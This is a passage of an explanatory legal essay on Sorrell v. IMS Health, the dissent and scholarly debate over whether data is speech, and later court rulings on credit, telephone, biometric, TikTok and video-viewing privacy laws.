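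She found another part of the majority's reasoning "nothing short of bewildering". The majority had said that the law burdened speech because detailing would be less effective without the records, but also that the law did too little for Vermont because its benefits depended on detailing becoming less effective. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since the law burdens the detailer first and saves the state money only after doctors change what they prescribe. But the majority did not dispute the trial judge's findings that detailing works and that the records make it work better, so its confidence that the saving was too remote is hard to share.

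### Speech or trade

The judges disagreed about whether selling a fact about a doctor is speech or commerce. It can clearly be both, as selling a newspaper is. The Supreme Court had called drivers' personal information "an article of commerce" when it upheld a federal law on its sale, but that case concerned Congress's power over interstate commerce, so it does not show that the First Amendment excludes such sales.

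Livingston's narrower test would protect a sale of information only if it served the purposes for which the Constitution protects speech, such as the pursuit of truth or the working of democracy. She granted that a scientist's data would pass but doubted that the data companies' reports would, because their contracts forbade customers to share the reports, an unusual rule for a publisher. Judges applying her test would have to decide which facts are worth protecting, and a confidential newsletter for investors might fail too. The majority avoided that problem by protecting information generally, but its approach gives a First Amendment argument to nearly any firm that deals in personal records.

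The comparison with beef jerky was weaker for drug companies, because they bought the records to decide whom to talk to and what to say. The court in *Ayotte* had set the companies' interests aside, but a court reviewing Vermont's law could not, because the law's third prohibition named them.

By the end of 2010, New Hampshire could keep pharmacy records from marketers because the records were treated as a commodity, while similar records in Vermont were treated as protected speech. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia had considered or passed bills like Vermont's. On December 13, Vermont asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. The companies, which had just won, had until January 12 to respond but did so within two days, perhaps because they too wanted a ruling that would bind every state. On January 7, 2011, the Court agreed to hear the case.

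## Sorrell v. IMS Health: why Vermont's law fell

On June 23, 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* that Vermont's limits on prescriber-identifying information violated the First Amendment. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the majority opinion, which the other conservative justices and Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote a dissent, which Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan joined.

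Many people outside the drug business cared about the result. The docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 10-779* (2010), lists 27 briefs from outsiders, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the financial data company Bloomberg, a group of academic scientists and an association of national advertisers. The federal government supported Vermont, and its lawyer argued alongside the state's on April 26.

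Vermont changed its account of the law at the Supreme Court hearing. In the lower courts it had said that pharmacies could sell the records for any purpose except marketing. Now it argued that they could sell them only under listed exceptions, such as health care research. The new reading made the law look more like a privacy law. Kennedy found the change troubling because people who bring free speech cases have a special interest in a prompt answer. He still accepted the new reading for the sake of argument, since he thought the law failed either way.

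### Who could still use the records

Kennedy first noted that, under Vermont's new reading of the law, a pharmacy could sell the records to a private or academic researcher, or to someone who wanted to send patients "educational communications" about treatment, but not to a drug company's marketers. Drug companies could not use the records for marketing even if they already had them. The law was therefore content-based, because access depended partly on what people meant to say, and speaker-based, because it depended partly on who they were. As Kennedy read the law, Vermont could give the records to academic groups to help them argue for generic drugs, but detailers could not use them to argue for brand-name ones.

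The law's unequal effects were intended, as the legislature's written findings showed, including its finding that marketers' goals often conflicted with the state's. The trial judge had also found that drug makers were essentially the only paying customers for the data and that their detailers promoted only brand-name drugs. Kennedy concluded that the law discriminated by viewpoint in practice. To show why purpose matters, he imagined a government that tried to stop a coming demonstration by requiring two years' notice for every parade permit. That rule would be unconstitutional even though it treated all marchers alike.

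Vermont had not banned anything a detailer might say, but Kennedy wrote that a burden on speech because of its content must meet the same standard as a ban, as the Court had held in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*. This reasoning matters for limits on targeting because laws that restrict data usually don't restrict the message itself. After *Sorrell*, a company can challenge such a law by showing that it makes certain messages harder to prepare.

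### Vermont's three replies

Vermont gave three reasons why the Court should review its law leniently. The first was that the law merely regulated commerce. Kennedy agreed that a law about commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and an ordinance against outdoor fires can stop a protester from burning a flag. Those laws target hiring and fires, but he thought Vermont's law targeted certain messages from certain speakers. The speakers' profit motive did not help the state, since people also produce a great deal of important expression to make money.

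Vermont next argued that its law only limited access to information. Pharmacies were legally required to record prescribers' names, so in the state's view the records resembled government files, which a state need not open to everyone. Vermont relied on the case about California's police records. Like the Second Circuit, Kennedy answered that Vermont's records were in private hands, so the state was stopping people from passing on information they already had. The company in the California case had also never tried to qualify for access, so the Court had assumed that its own speech was not injured, while the drug and data companies had good reason to claim such an injury. Eight justices in that case had joined separate opinions recognizing that a state can burden speech by choosing who sees even its own files. Kennedy's answer is hard to reconcile with Judge Livingston's view, in the court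 below, that a state may attach conditions to records it requires businesses to keep.

Finally, Vermont argued that selling, transferring and using the records was conduct, not speech, as the First Circuit had held when it likened such records to beef jerky. Kennedy replied that the Court had treated creating and sharing information as speech in earlier cases, including ones about beer labels and a credit report. He saw "a strong argument" that prescribing records were speech too, but did not decide the question. Even if the records were a mere commodity, he wrote, the law resembled one that forbade trade magazines to buy or use ink. Such a law would burden what those magazines could print, even though ink is not speech.

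### Why privacy did not save the law

Kennedy wrote that finding a law content-based and viewpoint-discriminatory is ordinarily "all but dispositive". Vermont objected that its law at most burdened advertising, which gets less protection. Kennedy thought the result would be the same under either test, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is easier for a state to pass. He assumed the interests Vermont named were significant.

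Vermont defended the law partly as a way to protect doctors' privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that doctors may want to keep their prescribing decisions confidential, but found that the law did little to help them. Pharmacies could share the records with anyone for any reason except marketing, and insurers, researchers, journalists and the state could use them. Vermont suggested that other rules, such as those of its pharmacy board, might stop pharmacies from disclosing the records. Justice Kennedy answered that those rules could not justify this law.

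Vermont also pointed to its consent form. Kennedy agreed that a privacy law can often survive if it leaves the decision to private people, because the government is then not choosing whom to silence. In 1970 the Court had upheld a law that let householders refuse mail from unwanted senders. Vermont gave doctors a narrower choice. They could release their records to everyone, including detailers, or keep them from detailers while insurers and state-funded advisers could still use them. Kennedy called this "a contrived choice" because a doctor could get a little privacy only by accepting the state's preference among speakers.

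The companies added that the law should have applied only to doctors who asked for its protection, as Maine's did. Kennedy thought such a default might burden less speech but would not necessarily save the law. A rule that lets people choose can still favor one side, for example by letting them block political messages from one party but not the other. The choices a legislature offers may therefore matter more than whether its rule is opt-in or opt-out.

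The legislature had also found that some detailers harassed doctors, but its findings mentioned only "a few" who felt coerced, and Kennedy noted that any doctor could leave a "No Detailing" instruction with the receptionist. As for patients' trust, some doctors accused detailers of spying, but Vermont had not explained why detailers' use of the records was more likely to upset people than the uses it allowed.

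Kennedy had a more basic objection to Vermont's fear that detailers would influence treatment. If marketing changes what doctors prescribe, he wrote, it does so because they find it persuasive, and "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". He allowed an exception for "circumstances far from those presented here" but did not say what they might be. The precedent he cited was about incitement to violence, so the exception may be very narrow.

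### Persuasion as the harm

Vermont's interests in public health and lower costs depended even more directly on the idea that detailing worked too well. At oral argument, the state's lawyer declined to acknowledge that the law was meant to inhibit detailing and change prescriptions, although the legislature had said so in its findings. Kennedy took this reluctance as a sign that the state's position was weak.

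Justice Kennedy compared the law to a state banning slogans, picket signs or daytime marches because it disliked a trend in public opinion. He wrote that a state also could not drive a lawful product off the market by banning truthful advertisements with endorsements or "catchy jingles". A state could argue its own case, as Vermont already did through its education program for prescribers, but its "failure to persuade does not allow it to hamstring the opposition".

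Kennedy said that these principles apply with full force when the listeners are doctors, whom he called sophisticated and experienced. Some Vermont doctors had testified that visits based on their records were "very helpful" because detailers could fit the message to their practice. The federal government supported Vermont but disputed its view that the dangers of new drugs outweigh their benefits. Kennedy thought the Constitution required informed people to settle such disagreements about medicine through speech.

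A state might defend a law protecting children or people in distress on the ground that they are less able to judge a sales pitch. It would have to explain why *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* doesn't control, since the Court there trusted ordinary shoppers to use drug prices sensibly and Kennedy quoted the case at length. Kennedy's comparison with jingles is less convincing. Everyone hears the same jingle, and a competitor can write a better one. A detailer with prescribing records can leave out whatever might put off a particular doctor, who cannot see the records that guided the choice. Kennedy treated this mainly as a service to the doctor and gave little attention to the imbalance in what the two knew.

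Vermont also never argued that detailing was false or misleading, or that its law would prevent such speech. Kennedy wrote that a state may regulate advertising based on its content if it has a "neutral justification", such as restricting price advertising in one industry because the risk of fraud is greater there. Evidence that tailored messages misled doctors more often than ordinary ones might have given Vermont that justification, but the New Hampshire trial had produced none.

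### What the Court left open

The majority did not decide whether records about people are speech. According to Bhagwat (2012), a law review article on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the Court touched on and then avoided the broader question of whether a flat restriction on disclosing data, with no special rule for marketers, abridges the freedom of speech.

The Court also did not say how strict "heightened" scrutiny is. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, an article in the Cato Institute's annual review of the Court's term, Richard Samp suggested that the majority used the familiar advertising test to postpone that question, because nearly every rule about advertising is content-based to some degree. Samp welcomed the ruling and had represented the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, in a brief in the case. He noted that the Court had borrowed its language about content-based burdens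 from cases that were not about advertising. That is mostly right, but Kennedy also relied on a 1993 decision against Cincinnati's ban on newsracks for commercial handbills.

Kennedy also did not say whether a law that allowed disclosure only in "a few narrow and well-justified circumstances" would survive. He wrote that such a law would present "quite a different case", and gave the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) as an example. Rules made under HIPAA, a 1996 federal law, limit how health care providers and insurers may disclose patients' medical records.

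This puts a legislature in an odd position, since a law that restricts more speech seems to have a better chance of surviving. Breyer objected that a wider ban cannot be the "more limited restriction" that the advertising test calls for. The majority's reasoning makes sense if the width of a privacy law is treated as evidence of its purpose. If a state closes the records only to its opponents, rather than to nearly everyone, it is probably trying to win the argument and not to protect privacy. But HIPAA also has many exceptions, and Breyer cited one of its rules as preventing medical specialists from buying patients' records to find new patients. If that is a fair description, the Court's model of a good privacy law also contains a special limit on marketing. The Court did not explain how many exceptions a law may have before it resembles Vermont's more than HIPAA.

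Samp read the opinion as allowing a state to limit advertising based on its content only to guard against consumers being misled, to ban advertisements that are false or propose something illegal, or to protect privacy. On this reading, a state can never restrict advertising because it dislikes how customers will respond. Privacy is the most useful of these grounds for a legislature that wants to limit targeting, but the state would have to show that it was protecting privacy consistently.

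### Breyer's dissent

Breyer, dissenting, wrote that the law affected expression only by depriving drug and data companies of information that could help drug companies create better sales messages. Detailers could still visit any doctor and tell the truth about their drugs. He would have asked whether the harm to speech was disproportionate to the state's legitimate goals, and would have given those goals significant weight. The Court had taken a similar approach in 1997, when fruit growers challenged a federal program that made them pay for collective advertising.

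Breyer's main reason for dissenting was that governments regulate commerce all the time, and much commerce takes place through speech. Drug makers had been heavily regulated since 1906. He gave examples of rules like Vermont's. Federal law can stop a car dealership that checks the credit scores of customers who want loans from using credit data to look for new customers. A utility regulator might order gas companies to record each household's consumption, then let them share the figures with researchers trying to save energy but not sell them to makers of gas stoves. Until *Sorrell*, he wrote, the Court had never held that the First Amendment prevents a government from restricting the use of information gathered under a legal mandate.

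Pharmacies had the prescribing records because of the rules on prescriptions and record-keeping. Without those rules, a pharmacy would know no more about who had recommended a drug than it does when a doctor tells someone to take aspirin. This is one of the dissent's better points about Vermont, but it would not apply to most behavioral data, because nobody requires a supermarket to run a loyalty card program or a website to count clicks.

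Breyer also thought that the labels "content-based" and "speaker-based" were of little use in judging economic regulation. Electricity regulators oversee what companies say about electricity, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the advertising of drugs but not of furniture. A regulator may make a cosmetics firm prove that its cleansing grains work, although critics of cosmetics need prove nothing. The FDA may stop a drug maker from recommending a drug for an unapproved use, while an independent researcher may still advise against that use. Laws against monopoly target monopolists. Breyer argued that if targeting a business triggers heightened scrutiny, courts would have to apply it "early and often".

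In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer warned of a return to *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Judges of that period often overturned economic laws because they disagreed with the policy. Kennedy answered by quoting the dissent in *Lochner*, where Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had written that the Constitution does not enact Herbert Spencer's *Social Statics*, a defense of minimal government. "It does enact the First Amendment," Kennedy added. His reply assumes that Vermont's law was about speech, which was the point in dispute.

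Samp thought Breyer's warning was misplaced because Vermont's legislature had openly set out to weaken detailing. He also accused Breyer of repudiating all the Court's protection for advertising, but that overstates Breyer's position. Breyer would have kept the *Central Hudson* test for laws that restrict advertising directly and used the weaker test for laws that affect it indirectly. Virginia's ban on price advertising would still have been unconstitutional under his approach. Samp was right, though, that the Court's liberals and conservatives had switched sides since 1976. Liberal justices created the protection for advertising that year over Rehnquist's dissent, and Breyer's *Sorrell* dissent cited Rehnquist's later dissent in *Central Hudson* three times.

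Breyer also argued that the law passed the *Central Hudson* test, disagreeing with Kennedy about the facts. He found no evidence that anyone in Vermont distributed prescribing records widely. The pharmacy rules made it unprofessional conduct to reveal practitioner information to unauthorized persons, and the exceptions in Vermont's law covered ordinary needs such as filling prescriptions and paying for them. He also found no evidence that anyone in Vermont used the records for counter-detailing. The state's education program did not use them, and the testimony Kennedy cited came partly from Pennsylvania. A state official had said that Vermont's office collected such data but had no counter-detailing effort at the time.

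Kennedy looked at what the law permitted, while Breyer looked at what people did. Breyer's approach seems fairer for judging how much harm the law had caused, since a state that has never used the records against detailers has done little to skew the debate. But companies had sued before the restrictions took effect, so an imbalance had had little time to appear, and nothing in the law prevented Vermont from starting to use the records that way the next year.

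Breyer was willing to trust the legislature about the law's benefits. A doctor needs to know whether a drug is safe, whether it works and what it costs, and none of this depends on what the doctor prescribed last month. In his view, tailoring the message therefore sold drugs by "diverting attention from scientific research". He cited testimony from the legislative record, including a former detailer's description of the data as the "greatest tool in planning our approach to manipulating doctors". His argument resembles the Vermont trial judge's. The harm it identifies is that companies would make the information doctors received less balanced, which is separate from persuasion itself. The FDA already requires "fair balance" in drug advertising.

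He also found the alternatives inadequate. Doctors could refuse to see detailers, but many rely on them for useful information, so they would have to choose between targeted visits and no visits. Programs promoting generic drugs had existed for years without stopping the sales practices Vermont disliked. Neither alternative would protect the confidentiality of records that data companies already had.

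The third prohibition, on drug companies' own use of the records, looked most like a rule about speech. Breyer thought the Court should not have reached it, because companies that could not obtain the records had nothing to use. If he had to decide the question, he would have upheld the prohibition for the same reasons as the other two. He ended by warning that the decision opened "a Pandora's Box" of challenges to ordinary regulation.

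### Is data speech?

The debate over privacy and free speech predates *Sorrell*. *No Exit* (2021), Hans's review of the decade after the case, traces it to a 2000 article by Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, who "reluctantly" concluded that rules protecting personal information could not pass constitutional tests. Neil Richards, a privacy scholar, replied in 2005 that most such rules either do not regulate protected speech or are permissible under existing doctrine. Both sides could cite passages from Kennedy's opinion.

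In *Supreme Court Invalidates Vermont Law Limiting Data Mining for Pharmaceutical "Detailing"*, Corn-Revere (2011) told his law firm's clients on the day of the ruling that the Court had rejected the comparison of prescription records to beef jerky and confirmed that facts are the building blocks of expression. His firm had filed a brief for advertisers' groups. He was right about the Court's sympathies but overstated the holding, since Justice Kennedy had been willing to assume that the records were a commodity.

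Jane Bambauer, a law professor, made the fullest case for the broad reading in *Is Data Speech?* (2014). She argued that privacy laws wrongly assume that collecting data is not speech, and that scholars who want to treat data differently have failed to find a real distinction between data and more traditional forms of expression. According to notes on a talk she gave, *Santa Clara Internet Law WIP part 4* (2013), she based the argument on a right to create knowledge, under which the First Amendment applies if a government stops people from knowing something because it does not want them to know it. Her definition of data covered handwritten notes, photographs and the records a server keeps automatically, even if nobody has looked at them.

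One objection is that the law restricts many transfers of information with few First Amendment problems. Securities law controls what companies tell investors, and harassment and antitrust law can punish people for words. *Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3* (2013) records law professor Frank Pasquale's comments on this problem during a discussion of Bambauer's paper. He thought her thesis could survive some of these examples, because a boss who demands sex in return for a job is using information to make a decision, and antitrust law forbids the collusion rather than the talk.

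That distinction would leave room for some privacy laws. A rule against using medical records to refuse someone a job restricts a hiring decision. Hans notes that Bambauer thought governments could write narrower protections, including limits on particular uses of data. But Vermont restricted the use of data to prepare sales pitches. If both the data and the pitch are speech, the distinction doesn't protect limits on targeting, and the broad reading would probably invalidate many of them.

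Kennedy partly supports this reading when he describes Vermont as asking for "an exception to the rule that information is speech". But his praise for HIPAA is evidence against it. If every limit on disclosing personal facts had to pass strict scrutiny, a federal law full of such limits would be a strange choice for the better model.

Richards defended the narrow reading in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015). He argued that under the broad reading, economic policy affecting data flows "would become almost impossible", since nearly all policy now affects data. In his view, as Hans summarizes it, Vermont lost because it wrote a bad law that discriminated against marketers. Richards compared the case to *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), where the Court held that a city could not punish only those fighting words that expressed views it disliked. He also compared the case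 to equal protection law, where judges worry about distinctions on certain suspect grounds but tolerate most others.

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (Butler, Iorio and McBrien, 2025) extends the narrow reading. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research center in Washington, filed it to defend a New Jersey law that limits the disclosure of certain people's home addresses and phone numbers. The brief argues that *Sorrell* treated data as an instrument of speech, like ink or a newsrack, and that restricting an instrument raises a First Amendment problem only when a state does so to disadvantage a viewpoint. Information can also be speech itself when it is part of a larger communication. For example, the price of a beer is speech when a brewer prints it on a label, but probably not when a shop sends it to a credit card company to collect payment.

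Butler and colleagues also argued that every privacy law covers some data but not all. HIPAA protects medical records but not salaries, and a federal law on video rentals protects viewing records but not medical ones. If covering only some data made a law content-based and therefore suspect, they reasoned, legislators would have to regulate all data identically or none at all.

This is a strong objection to applying strict scrutiny everywhere, but EPIC's account of the holding is too narrow. Neither precedent behind its comparisons was mainly about viewpoint. Cincinnati had removed newsracks for commercial handbills while keeping those for newspapers, which Kennedy described as a difference in content. Minnesota had taxed the ink and paper of a small group of publications, which he called a speaker-based burden. He wrote that a content- and speaker-based burden on protected expression was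 "sufficient" to justify heightened scrutiny. A law that singled out marketers for honest privacy reasons would probably still face that scrutiny.

It would have a much better chance of passing, however. Kennedy accepted that some content-based rules for advertising are valid, and in his closing pages he repeatedly objects that Vermont had restricted data "to advance its own side of a debate". The most plausible reading combines parts of the two. Singling out marketing was enough to make the Court look closely, but the law's poor fit with privacy and the legislature's wish to weaken one side made it fail.

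Even if data is speech, courts must decide how much protection it deserves. Samp thought a data company's reports would almost surely count as noncommercial speech because, although sold for profit, they do not propose a sale. They would then receive more protection than the advertisements companies prepare from them. Butler and colleagues found this contrary to common sense. They relied on a 1985 case about a false credit report, in which several justices reasoned that a report on a private matter sent to a few subscribers deserves less protection than public debate. Kennedy had cited the same case to show that a credit report is speech. The two uses are compatible because speech can receive less than full protection.

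*(Commercially) Speaking Privately*, a 2021 student note in the *George Washington Law Review*, took this middle position, arguing that selling users' information should count as speech, but as commercial speech under the *Central Hudson* test. Bhagwat, who feared that strict scrutiny would end privacy regulation, proposed a different approach. As Hans describes it, courts would treat personal data as less necessary to democratic self-government and so allow more regulation. This would protect a political pamphlet better than a shopping profile, but judges would have to decide which facts are necessary for self-government. A profile of a politician's donors or a doctor's prescribing might be hard to classify.

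Hans found that later Supreme Court decisions had made the narrow reading harder to rely on. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about signs, the Court held that a law that on its face distinguishes speech by content must pass strict scrutiny, whatever the government's motive. A legislature's neutral intentions might therefore do little to save such a law, at least outside advertising. Bhagwat argued in *When Speech Is Not “Speech”* that the Court could not keep defining speech so broadly, recognizing so few kinds of lower-value speech, and applying strict scrutiny to every content-based rule.

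Hans nevertheless thought that a good privacy law could pass even strict scrutiny. The Court had applied that test in seven free speech cases since *Sorrell*, and the government had won one, a 2015 case upholding Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. Hans argued that privacy could be as compelling an interest as trust in judges, and pointed out that the Court had required warrants before police could search a cell phone or obtain records of its location. Those cases show that the justices take personal data seriously, but they limit what the government may learn about people and do not establish that it may limit what a company says to its customers.

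According to Hans, the Supreme Court had not reviewed another privacy law on free speech grounds in the ten years after *Sorrell*, and the broad reading had "not gained much traction" in the lower courts. Hans had a stake in the question, having helped write a brief defending an Illinois privacy law, but also warned that there were too few decisions to show a trend. Still, several judges had by then upheld or refused to block limits on personal data, usually because they read *Sorrell* as a case about an unusually lopsided law.

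## Credit files, viewing records and face scans: privacy laws in court

Vermont's law failed in court, but since 2011 companies have lost many of their free speech challenges to other privacy laws. These laws can restrict how a company collects, discloses, or uses records. Judges have been most willing to uphold limits on collection. Their rulings on disclosure depend largely on whether the records go to a few paying customers or to the whole public. The law is least settled on limits on use, which two appeals courts had disagreed about well before Vermont passed its own.

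### Credit lists and telephone records

Trans Union, one of the three large American credit bureaus, kept files on the loans and payments of most American adults. It also sold marketers the names and addresses of people who had, for example, a car loan, a department store card or at least two mortgages. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law, lets credit bureaus release a report on someone only for certain purposes, such as deciding whether to lend to them. The Federal Trade Commission decided that the marketing lists were reports because lenders use the same facts to judge borrowers. It ordered Trans Union to stop selling the lists.

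In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order. The judges accepted that the lists were speech but thought they interested only the company and its business customers. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, giving the lists the reduced protection that several Supreme Court justices had given a private credit report in 1985. Trans Union argued that Congress could have let people opt out instead, but the judges answered that intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive rule. When the company asked them to reconsider, they added that the government could protect financial data only by restricting its release, because the release itself was the harm.

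The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, had been much harder on regulators in *U.S. West v. FCC* (1999). A telephone company has records of whom its customers call, when they call and which services they buy. Congress had required companies to get a customer's approval before using these records for most purposes other than providing the service, but had not defined approval. In 1998 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that customers had to opt in. A company could use a local customer's records to sell them another local service, but it needed their express permission to use the records to sell them a mobile phone plan.

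The FCC argued that U.S. West could still advertise to everyone. Two of the three judges replied that being able to address a general audience does not cure a restriction on addressing a chosen one. They applied the *Central Hudson* test and found no real evidence that this use of calling records had harmed customers, for example through embarrassment, harassment or identity theft. They also found that the FCC had not shown that an opt-out rule would fail to protect privacy adequately. The FCC cited a study in which many customers withheld permission when U.S. West asked, but the judges thought those customers might be indifferent or dislike marketing. Judge Mary Beck Briscoe dissented because she thought the company had disguised an ordinary dispute over the meaning of "approval" as a constitutional one.

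The two cases differ partly in who received the records. Trans Union sold facts about people to strangers, while U.S. West wanted to use its own records to talk to its own customers. The courts also required different evidence. The D.C. Circuit treated the release of financial facts as a harm in itself and did not ask whether anyone on a list had suffered from it, while the Tenth Circuit wanted proof of a further injury. Trans Union might well have won under the Tenth Circuit's approach, since receiving a catalog because of a car loan seldom leads to embarrassment or theft.

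Later rulings on communications records favored the regulators. In 2007, after people obtained phone records by impersonating customers, the FCC required companies to get customers' opt-in consent before giving their records to marketing partners and contractors. The D.C. Circuit upheld that rule in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. FCC* (2009). The court accepted as common sense that records are more likely to leak when more firms hold them, and considered opt-in only slightly more burdensome than opt-out.

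Maine went further in 2019 with a law that requires internet providers to get a customer's express consent before they use, sell or disclose records such as browsing history. The providers argued that the law singled them out, since websites and search engines could go on using similar records. In *ACA Connects v. Frey* (2020), a federal trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to rule for the providers on the written pleadings alone. They later dropped the suit. The law's survival is encouraging for legislators because, like the rule in *U.S. West*, it restricts a company's use of its own customer records, but the state never had to prove that the law works.

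### Limits on collection

The clearest ruling on collecting personal data came from a lawsuit against a newspaper. In 2011 the *Chicago Sun-Times* reported that police had arranged a lineup so that a witness would have trouble picking out the mayor's nephew, a suspect in a man's death. To show how closely the officers in the lineup resembled the nephew, the paper published their height, weight, hair and eye color, and month and year of birth, which it had taken from state driver records. The officers sued under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, a 1994 federal law that forbids obtaining or disclosing personal information from driver records except for listed purposes.

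In *Dahlstrom v. Sun-Times Media* (2015), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, considered the bans on obtaining and disclosing the records separately. It held that the ban on obtaining them restricted access to information, not speech, and so needed only a rational basis. The ban on disclosing them did restrict speech, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny. It ruled against the newspaper, partly because the paper had broken the law to get the details and partly because they added little to the story. The paper could still publish the officers' names and a photograph of the lineup.

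This suggests that a state can do more to stop a company from acquiring records than to stop it from talking about what it knows. However, the government held the driver records, and the Supreme Court has long let governments withhold their own files. A shop that records what its customers buy, by contrast, collects that information itself.

Illinois has the best-tested American limit on data collection by private companies. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it captures a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face geometry. Face scans do not record what people do, but the same opt-in rule could be written for clicks or purchases. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. The law exempts some banks and government contractors.

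Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to police, challenged the law. Clearview had copied more than three billion photographs from the internet, measured the faces in them with software, and built a database that could identify a stranger from a picture. It argued that it was gathering and analyzing public information, as a search engine or a researcher does, and that the law's exemptions favored some speakers over others. In *In re Clearview AI* (2022), a federal trial judge in Chicago found that the company's work combined speech and conduct, applied intermediate scrutiny and let the suits proceed. A state judge had reached the same result in 2021. When Clearview objected that it could hardly get consent from everyone in its pictures, the state judge answered that this difficulty resulted from the company's decision to scan billions of faces without considering the law.

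The Illinois law regulated one technical step, the face scan, and let the person in the picture decide whether to allow it. It did not stop Clearview from collecting or publishing photographs, or restrict what the company said about them. Butler and colleagues also cite a 2022 ruling that rejected a similar defense by the identity-checking company Onfido. Neither defense was tested at trial. In 2022 Clearview settled the state case by agreeing not to sell most private companies access to its database.

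The Supreme Court considered data collection in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell it or see it banned in the United States. The government argued that China could make ByteDance hand over data on some 170 million American users and could covertly manipulate what they watched. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It relied only on the concern about data, which it called content-neutral because it was unrelated to the videos on the app. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law without dissent.

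TikTok objected that Congress had singled it out and ignored other apps that collect similar data. The justices replied that a government may address part of a problem, and that TikTok's scale and foreign control justified special treatment. The ruling is a useful precedent for legislatures that want to limit tracking, because it shows that keeping data out of certain hands can be a content-neutral reason for a law, even one that shuts down a popular forum. But the justices stressed that their holding was narrow and noted how common data collection is. A state that singled out one American advertiser could not count on the same deference, since no foreign government would be involved.

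*Sorrell* and *TikTok* both involved laws that restricted certain companies' access to data. Vermont's law covered drug makers and marketers as a class, while Congress named TikTok and its owner. Vermont's legislators wrote that they wanted doctors to hear less from one side, but in *TikTok* the Court found that Congress would have passed its law because of concerns about data alone. A legislature worried about both privacy and persuasion would be wise to ask whether it would still pass the law if the messages persuaded no one.

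### Viewing records and their buyers

Since *Sorrell*, trial judges have mostly followed *Trans Union* when a company passes personal records to a few buyers. In *King v. General Information Services* (2012), a federal judge in Pennsylvania upheld another provision of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, one that generally forbids background-check companies to report arrests more than seven years old that did not end in a conviction. In *Boelter v. Hearst Communications* (2016), a New York judge refused to dismiss a magazine subscriber's suit against Hearst, which had passed subscribers' details to data companies. The suit relied on a Michigan law that protects records of what people read and watch. Both judges applied intermediate scrutiny. Butler and colleagues, who are advocates on this issue, say courts overwhelmingly do this for commercial disclosures of personal information.

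Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988, a year after the *Washington City Paper* published an article about the video rental history of Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee. A video store clerk had given a reporter the list of 146 films. The law forbids a "video tape service provider" to knowingly disclose information that identifies a consumer as having requested particular videos, unless the consumer consents or another exception applies.

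On October 14, 2026, the Supreme Court heard *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, a case about how this law applies to websites. Michael Salazar signed up for a free newsletter from 247Sports, a college sports site that Paramount owned, and watched videos on the site. The videos contained a Facebook tracking pixel, a small piece of code that reports what a visitor does, according to Balls &amp; Strikes' *The Supreme Court’s Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026). Salazar says Paramount used the pixel without his consent to tell Facebook what he watched, and that companies could then use the information to target ads at him.

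The justices have to decide who counts as a consumer, which the law defines as a "renter, purchaser, or subscriber of goods or services" from a video provider. Salazar says he subscribed when he signed up for the newsletter. Paramount replies that he subscribed to written e-mails, not videos. *Borked or Just Business* (Turley, 2026) reports that Paramount also accuses him of trying to turn a law about video stores into a ban on targeted advertising. Salazar had won a similar argument against the National Basketball Association in the Second Circuit before the Sixth Circuit ruled for Paramount.

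Observers of the hearing disagreed about where the Court was heading. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* reports that several justices feared a flood of lawsuits. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the Court was leaning the other way. Justice Elena Kagan told Paramount's lawyer, Paul Clement, that companies had two simple solutions: get consent or "stop selling people's private information". According to Kunzelman (2026), in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*, Clement suggested that companies might put everything behind a paywall instead. The Court had not announced a decision by early December.

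The ruling will probably not determine whether the First Amendment lets Congress protect viewing records. If Paramount wins, many free websites will fall outside the law and will not need a constitutional defense. A win for Salazar would give companies that share viewing data more reason to raise one, though they have had little success with it so far. In *Saunders v. Hearst Television* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts applied intermediate scrutiny and let a suit go forward over a news app that shared its users' viewing records with outside companies.

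Unlike Vermont's law, the video law applies whether the person who receives the records is a marketer, a journalist or a neighbor, which makes it hard to accuse Congress of taking sides. Its exception for marketing helps marketers, because it lets a provider disclose customers' names and addresses, and the subjects of the videos they choose, if the customers have had a chance to opt out. A company could argue that this exception makes the law content-based, but a marketer who did so would be objecting to a provision that benefits marketers.

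### Facts published to everyone

Courts have been much less tolerant of laws that stop people from publishing personal facts. California passed one in 2016 to fight age discrimination in Hollywood, with the support of the actors' union. Websites that sold subscriptions for finding work in entertainment had to remove a subscriber's age on request. In practice the law applied to IMDb, the film database, which had a paid service for professionals and a free public site. An actor who paid for the service could have her age removed from both.

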